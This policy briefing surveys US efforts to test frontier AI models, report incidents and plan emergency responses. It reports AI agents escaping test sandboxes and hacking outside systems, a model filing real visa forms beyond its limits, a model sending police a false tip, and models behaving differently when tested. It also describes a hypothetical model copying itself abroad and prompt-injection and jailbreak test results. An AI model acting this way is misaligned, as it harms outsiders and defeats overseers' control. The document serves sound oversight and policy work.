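The clearest physical result is Lux, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The laboratory had planned it for 2026 and had it running in time for the November ranking of the world's 500 fastest machines. Marshall's *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer* (2025) reported that Equinox, a machine with 10,000 Nvidia chips, was due at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago in the first half of 2026. The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) lists one supercomputer deployed in the first year, Lux, which suggests that Equinox is late. Argonne also plans Solstice, a machine ten times larger than Equinox.

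The official goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science within a decade. There is no agreed way to measure that, so in 2035 Gil could claim success using the same data a critic uses to deny it. When a congressman asked about measures in December 2025, Gil named ones that mostly describe the equipment rather than the discoveries: computing capacity, the size and quality of datasets, the models' ability to solve problems, and how many scientists use them.

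Some of his narrower aims are much easier to check, such as quantum computers that are no longer prone to errors by 2028, which he mentioned in Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026). *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, urges the department to choose challenges with measurable outcomes and Congress to insist on concrete goals. Genesis currently looks more like a large research initiative, such as the nanotechnology one, than a crash programme. That may suit science well, but it makes the Manhattan Project a misleading comparison.

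### A Manhattan Project for AGI

Others have proposed a government project to build advanced AI itself. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, made this its leading recommendation. It urged Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project, dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work.

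The commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign broad, multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority for defence orders, so that manufacturers would have to fill those orders before others.

#### The case for it

Supporters of a government project think that the first country with AGI could gain a lasting military and economic lead, because AGI could do the research needed to develop new weapons and better AI. If so, leaving the outcome to companies' investors would be reckless. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that AI companies could not protect their models from Chinese spies. He expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028.

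A single project might also be safer in one respect. Companies that compete for customers have a reason to cut testing short, but a government running the only project could pause without falling behind a competitor.

Gil has made a similar racing argument for Genesis. He told Congress in 2025 that if an adversary adopts AI for science faster, "they won't be 10% better. They'll be 1,000x better". The commission's 2025 report turned to quantum computing and called for a national goal of leading in it by 2030.

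#### The case against it

A race can make the danger worse. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that China would respond to an American bid for dominance. It could speed up its own work, sabotage the project or, in an extreme case, attack the data centres, which are too big to hide. *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the supporters' main premise, that AGI would be decisive, counts against a race. The more decisive AGI would be, the more reason a rival has to stop the country that is about to get it, and the less time anyone has to make sure people can control it. The commission also offered very little evidence that China was running a crash programme of its own.

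Warp Speed had no such problem. The coronavirus mutated, but it didn't work harder because it had heard about Slaoui's budget.

Another objection is that a single project would concentrate power. Whoever directed it could use its models for surveillance, propaganda or military planning, and few people could refuse. In a 2024 essay for the research group Forethought, Rose Hadshar considered merging Western efforts into one project and opposed it, mainly because of this risk. Several competing companies can at least expose and check each other, though this protection weakens if one of them gets far ahead.

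The practical objection has become stronger since 2024. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or more than $30 billion in today's money, and no company had already built a bomb. AI companies already have the best models and most of the specialists, and they spend many times that amount each year on data centres. Even Genesis gives its researchers access to companies' frontier models. The government can also influence these companies without owning a project, as the export controls on Anthropic's models showed.

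Aschenbrenner's point about spies is still sound despite most of these objections. But the government could help companies protect their models without joining a race, and for much less money.

### Would a protective programme do better?

A president could use the Warp Speed method for defences against the harm that AI might help people do. The conditions give a rough way to compare the options:

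| | Measurable goal | Ready science | Money at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Warp Speed | Yes: doses by a date | Largely | Yes |
| Genesis Mission | Only for some parts | Varies by challenge | Little new money |
| Race to AGI | No agreed finish line | Unproven, above all for control | Not without Congress |
| Securing critical software | Yes, if officials name the software | Largely | Not yet |
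| Respirators for essential workers | Yes: masks and people fitted | Yes | Not yet |

Protective programmes do better on goals and science. They are also less likely to start a race, because a rival has little reason to panic when American hospitals become harder to hack, and the rival can install the same repaired software.

In biological defence, a good candidate for a crash programme would be supplying reusable respirators to the workers who keep power, water and food supplies going, because the masks already exist and work against any airborne germ. "Stop engineered pandemics" is too vague a goal. Genesis includes a six-agency effort to detect biological threats and trace their source, which is promising but still at the research stage. Vaccines could lack political support, since the Health Department began winding down 22 mRNA projects, worth about $500 million, in August 2025.

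#### One candidate: 500 critical programs

Software security is harder than buying masks, so it is a better test of the method. Power companies, hospitals and banks rely on open-source programs, and volunteers maintain many of these in their spare time. A software company has a commercial reason to fix its own product, but nobody has much reason to pay for fixes to open-source programs.

The goal is to start in January 2027 and, by 30 June 2028, secure the 500 open-source programs that critical infrastructure depends on most and get the repaired versions installed.

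The Homeland Security Secretary would be responsible for the result and would oversee two managers. A technical director, hired from industry or DARPA, would choose the programs and the methods. A senior CISA official would get the repairs to utilities and hospitals. Defense contracting staff could sign the agreements, as they did in 2020. CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025, so it would have to hire before it could deliver the repairs.

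**Methods.** The director should back several approaches at once, as Slaoui did. AI tools can find and patch flaws. Engineers can rewrite old code in languages that prevent common memory errors, and can prove mathematically that small, vital pieces of code behave as intended. The science is fairly mature. In the final of a DARPA contest in August 2025, automated systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Frontier models have since become much better at finding and patching flaws.

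The government could promise to pay a fixed price for each repair that a program's maintainers accept. It should also pay the maintainers for the time they spend reviewing patches.

**Cost.** No agency has published an estimate for such a programme, but a rough one is possible:

- Repairs at $200,000 to $1 million per program: $100–500 million.
- Help with installation for 5,000 small utilities and hospitals, at $50,000 to $100,000 each: $250–500 million.
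- Testing and management: $50–100 million.

The total is $400 million to $1.1 billion, at most about 6% of Warp Speed's 2020 budget. The installation figure is the least certain because some hospitals' equipment is so old that they would have to replace it.

**Test of success.** Before work starts, outside testers would pick 50 of the software programs at random, attack them for a month with the best AI model available, and count the serious flaws. They would repeat this at the end on a new random sample. The programme would pass if they found 90% fewer serious flaws with the same model and at least 80% of a random sample of operators had installed the repairs. Testers should also try the newest model, since attackers will have it by then, and publish that result separately. The testers must be independent of the programme's managers, as the FDA was in 2020.

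The requirement to count installations is a lesson from the winter of 2020, when millions of vaccine doses sat unused in freezers. A repair protects no one until a hospital installs it, and Homeland Security generally can't force a private hospital to do so.

Funding is the one condition that this programme does not meet. Congress would have to pass an emergency appropriation early in 2027 for the 18 months of work to finish before Trump leaves office. Through the normal budget, work could not start before October 2027 and would end in spring 2029, after he has left.

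## Finding out what frontier models can do

A crash programme to secure software makes sense only if someone in the government knows how good frontier models are at attacking it. Most other decisions about AI also depend on knowing what the leading models can do and how they go wrong. Without that knowledge, a president can't tell which dangers need money this year and which can wait. The companies have most of this knowledge, because they build the models, test them first and watch their own employees use them.

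Officials can learn about the models in four ways:

| Channel | What officials can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Government testing | What a model can do, measured the same way for every company | Companies decide whether and when to hand over a model |
| Company disclosure | Results of a company's own tests, including tests of unfinished models | The company chooses what to include |
| Intelligence | What foreign laboratories are building, and who is trying to steal American models | It covers little of what American companies do |
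| Incident reports | How models fail outside planned tests | Nobody can report a failure that nobody noticed |

US law sharply restricts spying on Americans, so the intelligence agencies can't watch a laboratory in San Francisco as they would one in Beijing. They are most useful for comparing American models with foreign ones. Before asking a company to hold back a model, a president will want to know how soon a Chinese company will have something similar. The government can learn part of this without spying, because anyone can download and test many of the best Chinese models.

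### CAISI's tests, money and staff

Biden's Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency that develops measurement methods and has no power to regulate AI companies. The first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left soon after Trump took office and later joined Anthropic, Goldman reports. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI and gave it more work on national security and foreign models. By October 2026 it was signing documents as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in line with Trump's order on vocabulary.

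Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with the institute in August 2024, almost two years before Google, Microsoft and xAI did. The 2026 agreements, which are voluntary like the earlier ones, let CAISI examine models before and after release and do research with the companies.

In a typical test, evaluators choose a dangerous task that they can score, such as breaking into a practice computer system, and give the model tools and plenty of time. They often use a version without the usual safeguards, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. Then they compare the result with earlier models or human experts. Separate tests measure how easily a user could get round the safeguards. The capability score is best read as a minimum, since someone with better tools may get more out of the same model. Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

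CAISI's September 2025 report on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, shows what such tests can reveal. Evaluators gave AI agents ordinary tasks and hid malicious instructions in the material the agents had to read. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running on American frontier models. When evaluators used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

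Those numbers are useful to anyone choosing a model to buy. But CAISI's public reports since 2025 have mostly concerned Chinese models, and buyers also need to know the faults of American ones. In 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Goldman she feared that evaluations would become "another political tool". Publishing results for American and Chinese models in the same form would be the best protection against this.

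Congress approved $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement in January 2026, and up to $10 million to expand CAISI. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year with benefits, $10 million would pay for 40 specialists for a year, with nothing left for computers. The America First Policy Institute considers CAISI underfunded compared with similar institutes abroad.

CAISI's leadership has been unstable too. In April 2026 officials dismissed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, days after he became director. Unnamed officials complained that nobody had told them about his appointment. His replacement, Chris Fall, came from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term.

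Even a well-funded CAISI would have only a partial view of the risks in frontier models. Gary McGraw, who heads the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, says his institute has identified 23 security risks inside the "black box" of these models, where only the companies can deal with them. Rob van der Veer of the Software Improvement Group says that passing a test doesn't make a model secure, so anyone who builds a system around it should assume the model can still fail.

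### A civilian or an intelligence agency

Executive Order 14409 gave NSA the decisive role in testing models' cyber capabilities. The law firm Ropes & Gray called this a significant choice because it puts an intelligence agency in the lead for evaluating commercial products. The order covers only cyber capabilities, and CAISI still has the role the AI Action Plan gave it for other national security risks, such as models helping people make biological weapons.

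The two agencies work together. In November 2024 CAISI's predecessor formed a group with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security Departments and the National Institutes of Health to pool their testing expertise, and NSA took part through Defense. In October 2026 CAISI wrote guidance on AI incidents with CISA and NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. But only people who have read the unpublished framework know which of the two agencies a company with a new model should approach first.

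The best argument for having NSA test models is its expertise. Its staff break into foreign networks, so they can tell whether an attack devised by a model is new or whether skilled hackers have used it for years. They may also know which weaknesses a foreign government is exploiting, which a civilian tester might never find out. NSA has no such advantage in biology, in chemistry or in testing a model's tendency to ignore instructions. CAISI can call on the Energy Department's laboratories and the National Institutes of Health, and its parent agency has spent more than a century developing methods of measurement.

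Secrecy makes the cyber tests harder to cheat, but Ropes & Gray pointed out that the public can't comment on the criteria, as it usually can when the government sets standards. A bad test can therefore stay in use for a long time, because few people can spot the mistake.

Companies' trust is harder for NSA to win. NSA protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, and a model that finds new software flaws would help with both. A company that hands one over might reasonably ask whether NSA will report the flaws or keep some for its own use. Suspicion of NSA has already caused trouble for NIST. In 2006 NIST approved a method for generating random numbers that NSA had promoted, and documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 strengthened suspicions that NSA had built in a back door. NIST withdrew the method in 2014. Foreign developers have more reason to hesitate, because their own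 governments may object to them giving a model to an American spy agency.

As a civilian agency, CAISI should be able to publish more than NSA, but only if the White House lets it. Its civilian status hasn't protected it much. Officials made its staff take down a web page in May and pause their public reports that summer.

On balance, companies should deal with CAISI, and NSA should run the tests that depend on secret information. Both should report to the same White House official, and CAISI should publish a short summary of the results for each model on sale unless the chief of staff agrees to an exception. Giving everything to NSA would be simpler, perhaps faster for cyberattack testing, and would end the quarrels between the two agencies. But hospitals, banks and state governments would have to take officials' word for what the models can do, and another agency would still have to run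 the tests for biological weapons.

### The British comparison

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a civilian department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and works with the country's cybersecurity agency. In 2025 it advertised a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its budget is around eight times what Congress set aside to expand CAISI, though the comparison is rough because CAISI can also use some of its parent agency's resources.

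On 1 December 2026 the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. This one imitates a company with good security, and its designers left no deliberate way in. The two OpenAI models took control of it without human help in every run that finished, and did original security research along the way. The median cost of an attempt was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. In April, the institute had reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to succeed on a much smaller and weaker network.

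The institute also explained that the test was easier than a real attack because the models ran without safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more access at the start than the designers intended.

A minister with no technical training can draw useful conclusions from these results. Models are improving so quickly that a defence plan from the spring is already out of date. At this price, a criminal who got hold of such a model without its safeguards could afford to try hundreds of networks. Given the test conditions, it would be wrong to announce that any bank could be breached tomorrow. The conditions also suggest asking the institute to repeat the test with defenders at work.

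The results are just as useful to people outside government. NSA may have better ones, but the head of security at a hospital in Ohio can't read them and has to rely on the British results. The institute also provided a check on OpenAI's decision to put both models in its own "Critical" category for cyber risk, and thought its findings supported that rating. A tester that sometimes confirms a company's warnings will be more credible when it disputes a company's claim that a model is safe.

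Britain hasn't solved the problem of access, though. Its institute relies on companies' cooperation, just as CAISI does, and OpenAI had already released both models when the report came out. Publishing test results could also point criminals to the most capable models. This risk seems small for models that anyone can already buy, provided the institute leaves out the methods of attack.

### Models that stay inside the company

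The most capable models may never go on sale. On 24 November 2026, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to control in tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also discussing whether to keep future models for the companies' own use. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe.

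Executive Order 14409 handles this situation badly. Developers can consult the government about models still under development, but the access window is counted back from a planned release date. If a company decides that a model is too dangerous to release, there is no such date. The government could therefore learn the least about models that their developers consider especially dangerous.

A president who sees only public models would be planning for outdated dangers. AI systems still in testing have already harmed outsiders. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and then hacked Hugging Face. Thieves could also steal an unreleased model, and a company can use one to build its successor, which may bring the next jump in capability forward by months.

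The Axios report warrants caution because it relied heavily on insiders, who disagree about how serious the problem is, and because AI companies can benefit when investors expect something extraordinary. But a president shouldn't have to judge the problem from a news story. CAISI or NSA staff could learn a good deal in a week with the models.

Biden's approach came closer to covering internal models. The reporting duty in his 2023 order applied whether or not a developer planned to release the model. The Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but never completed the rule, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. State officials may therefore have information about these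 models that the White House lacks.

Trump could ask companies to notify the White House when a model passes a danger threshold in their own tests, and again before employees start to use it widely. Testers could work on the company's premises so that no copy of the model has to leave the building. The companies' main objection would probably be that, after the export controls on Anthropic's models in June, a frank report could get their own models withdrawn. Companies would notify the White House more often if it said beforehand which findings would lead to restrictions and which would lead only to more tests. If a company still refused, compelling it would require action by Congress or a much more contentious use of the Defense Production Act.

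### Incident reports

Incidents can reveal model behavior that planned tests miss. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic described several in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. In one, a model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. The copy didn't load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government, and it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

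In July, another model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police learned what had happened in early October. The police called the delay unacceptable, although they had marked the tip as spam. Because most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed, a rule requiring companies to report within 24 hours of discovery would have saved a few days at most. Faster detection would have helped far more, which requires companies to monitor their agents as they work.

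Other companies have been slow to disclose incidents after discovering them. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics site, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI apologised and said it should have shared its early findings before finishing its investigation. Google took nearly two months to disclose that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked.

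No federal law clearly requires companies to report such events. State and European rules cover some of them:

- California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
- New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours from the beginning of 2027.
- The European Union requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Its AI Office found OpenAI's report on Hugging Face inadequate and opened an investigation.

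The definitions are a bigger problem than the time limits. The three states use essentially the same narrow definition, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met it. Even the European definition may not cover the Hugging Face attack, which caused no deaths and disrupted no critical infrastructure.

#### What counts as an incident

According to Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026), the visa applications prompted the Super Intelligence Force's first action, an instruction to companies to report and fix rogue behaviour. On 16 October CAISI, NSA and CISA published the more precise *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). It defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break the limits its operator has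 set. The incident counts even if it affects no one outside the company. It doesn't count if an attacker tricked the agent into the action, because someone did instruct the agent.

This definition would cover the visa applications, which ordinary cybersecurity rules could easily miss because nobody's system was attacked. It also covers models in training, including those that never go on sale. The three agencies also ask companies to report near-misses, meaning events that could easily have become incidents. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) described the document as the government's most detailed guidance on securing the environments where companies test models. All ten of the document's practices are voluntary, including notifying the government, and it leaves a severity scale for incidents to future work.

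#### Emil Michael's reporting system

Emil Michael is designing a reporting system for the task force that will cover breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. He has to avoid creating another place to report. A company could soon have to report to Michael's system, the three agencies' own channels and three state offices, each with its own form. An engineer in an emergency would have to work out which to notify first. One federal form that goes to all the agencies would be an improvement.

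Under the system, the company should send a short first notice within a day or so, even if half of it turns out to be wrong, and a full account later. It should also be required to tell the victim directly. The Philadelphia police, for example, didn't need a complete analysis of the model to discard a false tip.

Officials sometimes need to know quickly whether AI is involved in an incident. On 13 November a reported telecommunications failure grounded flights across the United States. When a reporter asked Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin whether AI might be responsible, he said he couldn't rule anything out (Hendrix 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*). With a working system, his staff could at least have checked whether any company had reported an agent out of control that day.

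The hardest part will be getting companies to be honest. Hoefer notes that a good report explains what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it, which prosecutors and plaintiffs' lawyers also want to know. Andrew Ferguson's place on the task force makes honesty harder to get, because his Federal Trade Commission is already investigating two of the companies that would submit reports.

One solution comes from aviation, where pilots have been able since 1976 to report their mistakes to NASA instead of the Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish them. NASA removes the names and looks for patterns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but crimes and accidents are not protected. CAISI could collect similar reports from AI companies, because it also has no power to punish anyone. The protection should cover near-misses and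 small incidents that a company reports promptly, but not serious harm or anything the company tried to hide. Ferguson could promise not to use such reports in his own cases, but only Congress could keep them out of private lawsuits.

OpenAI already publishes some of this information voluntarily. In September it disclosed six more cases of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour and promised regular reports, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Officials shouldn't punish disclosure by treating the company that reports the most incidents as the most dangerous, because it may just have better monitoring.

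### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six AI executives signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, better known as the White House Accord. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop models, did not sign.

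The accord has four parts. Each company promises to have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from hacking other systems. It also promises an internal team with enough authority to oversee those controls. An independent outside auditor checks whether the controls work, and a committee of the company's board reviews the findings. The text adds that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

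The September text contained no deadlines. The task force agreed dates with the companies in early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company forms its internal safety team, hires an auditor and announces a timetable for its technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it has minimum standards for those controls in place and aims to have held a meeting of the board committee.

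There is no date by which the auditors have to finish.

#### Whether voluntary promises are enough

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). He argued that frontier models are too complex for outsiders to examine easily. Zuckerberg presented the accord as a start. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed it as a step towards self-regulation that leaves other questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center disagreed. He thought only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the risks (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

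Speed is the best argument for the accord. The companies will have had about three months to set up teams and hire auditors, while Congress has debated AI for years without passing a general law on its safety. A voluntary scheme can also change quickly when a control doesn't work.

Earlier experience is less encouraging. In July 2023 Biden obtained voluntary commitments on testing and security from seven companies, and more signed later. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues compared 16 signatories' public conduct with those promises and gave them only about half marks on average. Commercial pressure explains some of the shortfall. According to a New York Times report that Duball cites, OpenAI's staff had raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face attack, while executives were pushing for faster testing. An internal team would need to be able to win such arguments against its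 own managers.

The accord has some legal force behind it. If a company tells customers that an independent auditor checks its models, but never gives the auditor access to them, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the claim as deceptive. A company that sells shares to the public could face similar legal trouble over what it tells investors. But these laws punish false statements, so a company can avoid liability by promising very little.

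The audit is the weakest part, because the companies choose and pay their auditors, and nobody has established what qualifies a firm to audit a frontier model. Accounting had a similar problem until 2002, when Congress responded to the Enron scandal by creating a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. Clayton knows that arrangement because he used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the board. CAISI could start on a modest version for AI by publishing what auditors should test and how much access they need.

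The auditors' findings go to the companies' own boards, and none of the December steps gives the government a copy. The auditors may have examined models that CAISI and NSA have never seen. Clayton and Cairncross, who run the task force's working group on the accord, could ask for the findings in January, before the first board committees meet.

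## Preparing for an AI emergency

Testing and incident reports can give a president early warning, but some dangers will leave only hours to act. Officials who haven't planned together tend to spend those hours working out who is in charge. They can settle five things beforehand:

1. Who declares the emergency. Several officials can declare one, and each kind of declaration brings different money and powers.
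2. Who leads, and who decides when two agencies want opposite things.
3. Which legal powers apply to the companies involved.
4. Who speaks to the companies, to allied governments and to the public.
5. How it ends, which means who judges that the danger has passed and gives up the extra powers.

The federal government has detailed plans for responding to hurricanes and fairly good ones for cyberattacks and epidemics, but very few for an AI model that its developer can't control.

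### Three scenarios

#### A large cyberattack

If criminals used a frontier model to shut down several hundred hospitals and water plants in one night, three agencies would divide the federal response under Presidential Policy Directive 41, which Obama signed in 2016. The FBI would pursue the attackers, Homeland Security (now through CISA) would help the victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence would gather what the intelligence agencies know. After a serious attack, the three form a joint group, as they did in December 2020 when Russian spies got into government networks through software made by SolarWinds.

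The directive is older than CAISI and the post of National Cyber Director, so it gives neither a role. The first dispute would probably be over when the company that made the model should close the attackers' accounts. The FBI might want the accounts left open for a day to trace the attackers, while CISA would want them closed at once. Neither agency can overrule the other, so the dispute would go to the NSC.

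Jay Clayton would also be in an awkward position. The directive gives him a supporting role as director of national intelligence, but many people would expect him to lead because he chairs the Super Intelligence Force.

If the attackers had stolen the model and were running it on their own computers, there would be no account to close. Defenders might need urgent access to an equally capable model. Such access would be closer to the early access for "trusted partners" in Executive Order 14409 than to anything in the 2016 directive.

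#### Help with a biological weapon

In the second case, an AI company's staff notice a user who has spent weeks asking how to make a virus more contagious and seems to be buying equipment. Nobody is ill yet. The FBI leads on such threats and has a weapons-of-mass-destruction specialist in each field office, so the company would know roughly whom to call. If people fell ill, a plan called the Biological Incident Annex would bring in the Health Department for the medical response and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate other help.

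Before an outbreak, it is unclear which agency would judge whether other users could get the same help from the model, and whether to ask the company to restrict everyone's access. CAISI is the obvious choice, but the FBI would have the evidence and might not want to share it during an investigation.

It has long been unclear which federal agency should lead the response to an outbreak. In 2019 the Health Department ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion, in which 19 federal agencies and 12 states responded to a simulated flu pandemic. The participants couldn't agree on which federal agency was in charge. The department had a draft report on the problem by October 2019. In March 2020, while Covid was already spreading, the White House moved the lead for the response from the Health Department to FEMA. Congress created a White House pandemic office in 2022 to prevent a repeat, but Trump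 left it almost unstaffed in 2025.

#### A developer loses control of a model

Suppose, in the third case, that engineers discover an unreleased model has copied itself to rented servers in three countries. No public federal plan was written for this. The closest is Homeland Security Presidential Directive 5, issued in 2003, which makes the Homeland Security Secretary responsible for coordinating the response to domestic emergencies that involve several agencies, so the secretary would lead by default.

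Other agencies would have good claims to lead the response. The NSA has the people best able to find the model on foreign servers. CAISI may have tested an earlier version. The FBI could open a criminal investigation, though possibly no one committed a crime. Meanwhile, the company would be making the most important decisions alone, such as whether to shut down its own copy of the model or keep it running to learn what the other copies might do.

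The 2016 cyber directive would probably apply once an AI model broke into somebody else's network. It fits much less well if the model is misbehaving inside its developer's own data centre, because nobody has attacked anything. Officials could lose hours arguing about which kind of event they faced.

### What the law allows

No statute clearly lets a president order an American company to switch off a model, although Congress has draft laws on the subject. A president would have to ask the company or rely on a law meant for something else.

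| Law | What it permits | What it does not permit | Disputed or unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, 1950 | Putting government orders ahead of a company's other work, gathering information about industry, and protecting competitors from antitrust claims when they cooperate under an approved plan | It contains no plain power to stop a company from using its own product | Whether the power to "allocate" facilities and services covers withholding computing power |
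| International Emergency Economic Powers Act, 1977 | Freezing assets and blocking dealings that involve foreign interests, once the president has declared an emergency over a largely foreign threat | Regulating purely domestic dealings, or the exchange of "informational materials" | Whether a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, are informational materials |
| Export Control Reform Act, 2018 | Requiring a licence to send technology abroad or share it with foreigners in the United States | Stopping Americans from using a model at home | Whether using a model over the internet counts as an export |
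| Communications Act, 1934, section 706 | Closing or taking over wire communication facilities in a war or threat of war | Using that power in a peacetime accident | Whether a law from the telegraph age covers the internet or data centres |
| Cyber Response and Recovery Act, 2021 | Letting the Homeland Security Secretary declare a significant incident, coordinate federal help and draw on a special fund | Giving orders to private companies | Whether harm from a model that nobody hacked is an incident |
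| Stafford Act, 1988 | Sending federal money, supplies and staff to states | Giving orders to AI companies | Whether a cyberattack can be a "major disaster" if it causes no fire, flood or explosion |

Officials turn first to the Defense Production Act. When Biden used it to require safety reports in 2023, critics objected that its information-gathering section exists to help the government survey defence industries, not to supervise a new technology. Defenders pointed to the section's very broad wording. Trump revoked Biden's order before a court ruled on the dispute. Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it, so lawyers would have to check that the part they wanted to use was still in force.

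In February 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Lawyers disagreed about whether he could. The act lets the government require a company to fill its orders first, but it is much less clear whether the government can use the act to make a company sell something different from what it already sells.

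The 1977 emergency powers act is best suited to the cyberattack, provided the attackers are foreign. It is poorly suited to an accident in California, at least until a copy of the model reaches a foreign server. Courts have also read the act more narrowly than presidents have. In 2020 judges blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok partly because the act exempts informational materials, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act doesn't authorise tariffs.

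The Stafford Act is more flexible than its wording suggests. Trump declared a nationwide emergency over Covid in March 2020 and then approved major disaster declarations for every state, which no president had done for a disease before. The Act would help hospitals after an attack but would not prevent one.

Congress has defined the government's emergency powers much more clearly for electricity than for AI. If the president declares a grid security emergency, the Energy Secretary can give power companies binding orders for 15 days at a time. If an AI model were attacking a utility, the government could therefore give firmer instructions to the utility than to the AI company.

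In a crisis, most companies would probably do what the White House asked, even if the law didn't require it. Legal authority would matter if a company thought the officials were wrong, or feared that shareholders would sue it for shutting down a product without a legal order.

Emergency declarations under these laws also last for different periods. A declaration by the Homeland Security Secretary lasts up to 120 days and a public health emergency lasts 90, though officials can renew both. A national emergency lasts a year, and the president can renew it indefinitely. None of the laws includes a test for deciding that a model is back under control.

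### Studies and exercises

In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (July 2024), Wasil and colleagues examined how well the federal government could detect and respond to threats much like these three. Their cyber scenario was the theft of a model by a foreign government. They called for explicit plans for each threat. They also noted that to halt a dangerous system quickly, officials would need to know where the major data centres were and have some way to shut one down.

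The government knows more now than it did in 2024, because companies have since signed testing agreements. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for adding AI to CISA's incident response playbooks and for a centre where companies and agencies could share warnings about AI threats. But how to halt a system is about as open a question as it was in 2024.

Four months after the plan, a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, judged it a good foundation with gaps in authority and detail. Egan, Michaels and Withers, in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, recommended that the government:

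- make CAISI the lead agency for AI risks and fund it properly;
- set up a working group on AI and national security under OSTP and the NSC;
- write contingency plans for particular scenarios, so that policy can change quickly;
- hold regular exercises with companies and non-profit organisations;
- review each incident afterwards;
- discuss incident response with other countries, including adversaries.

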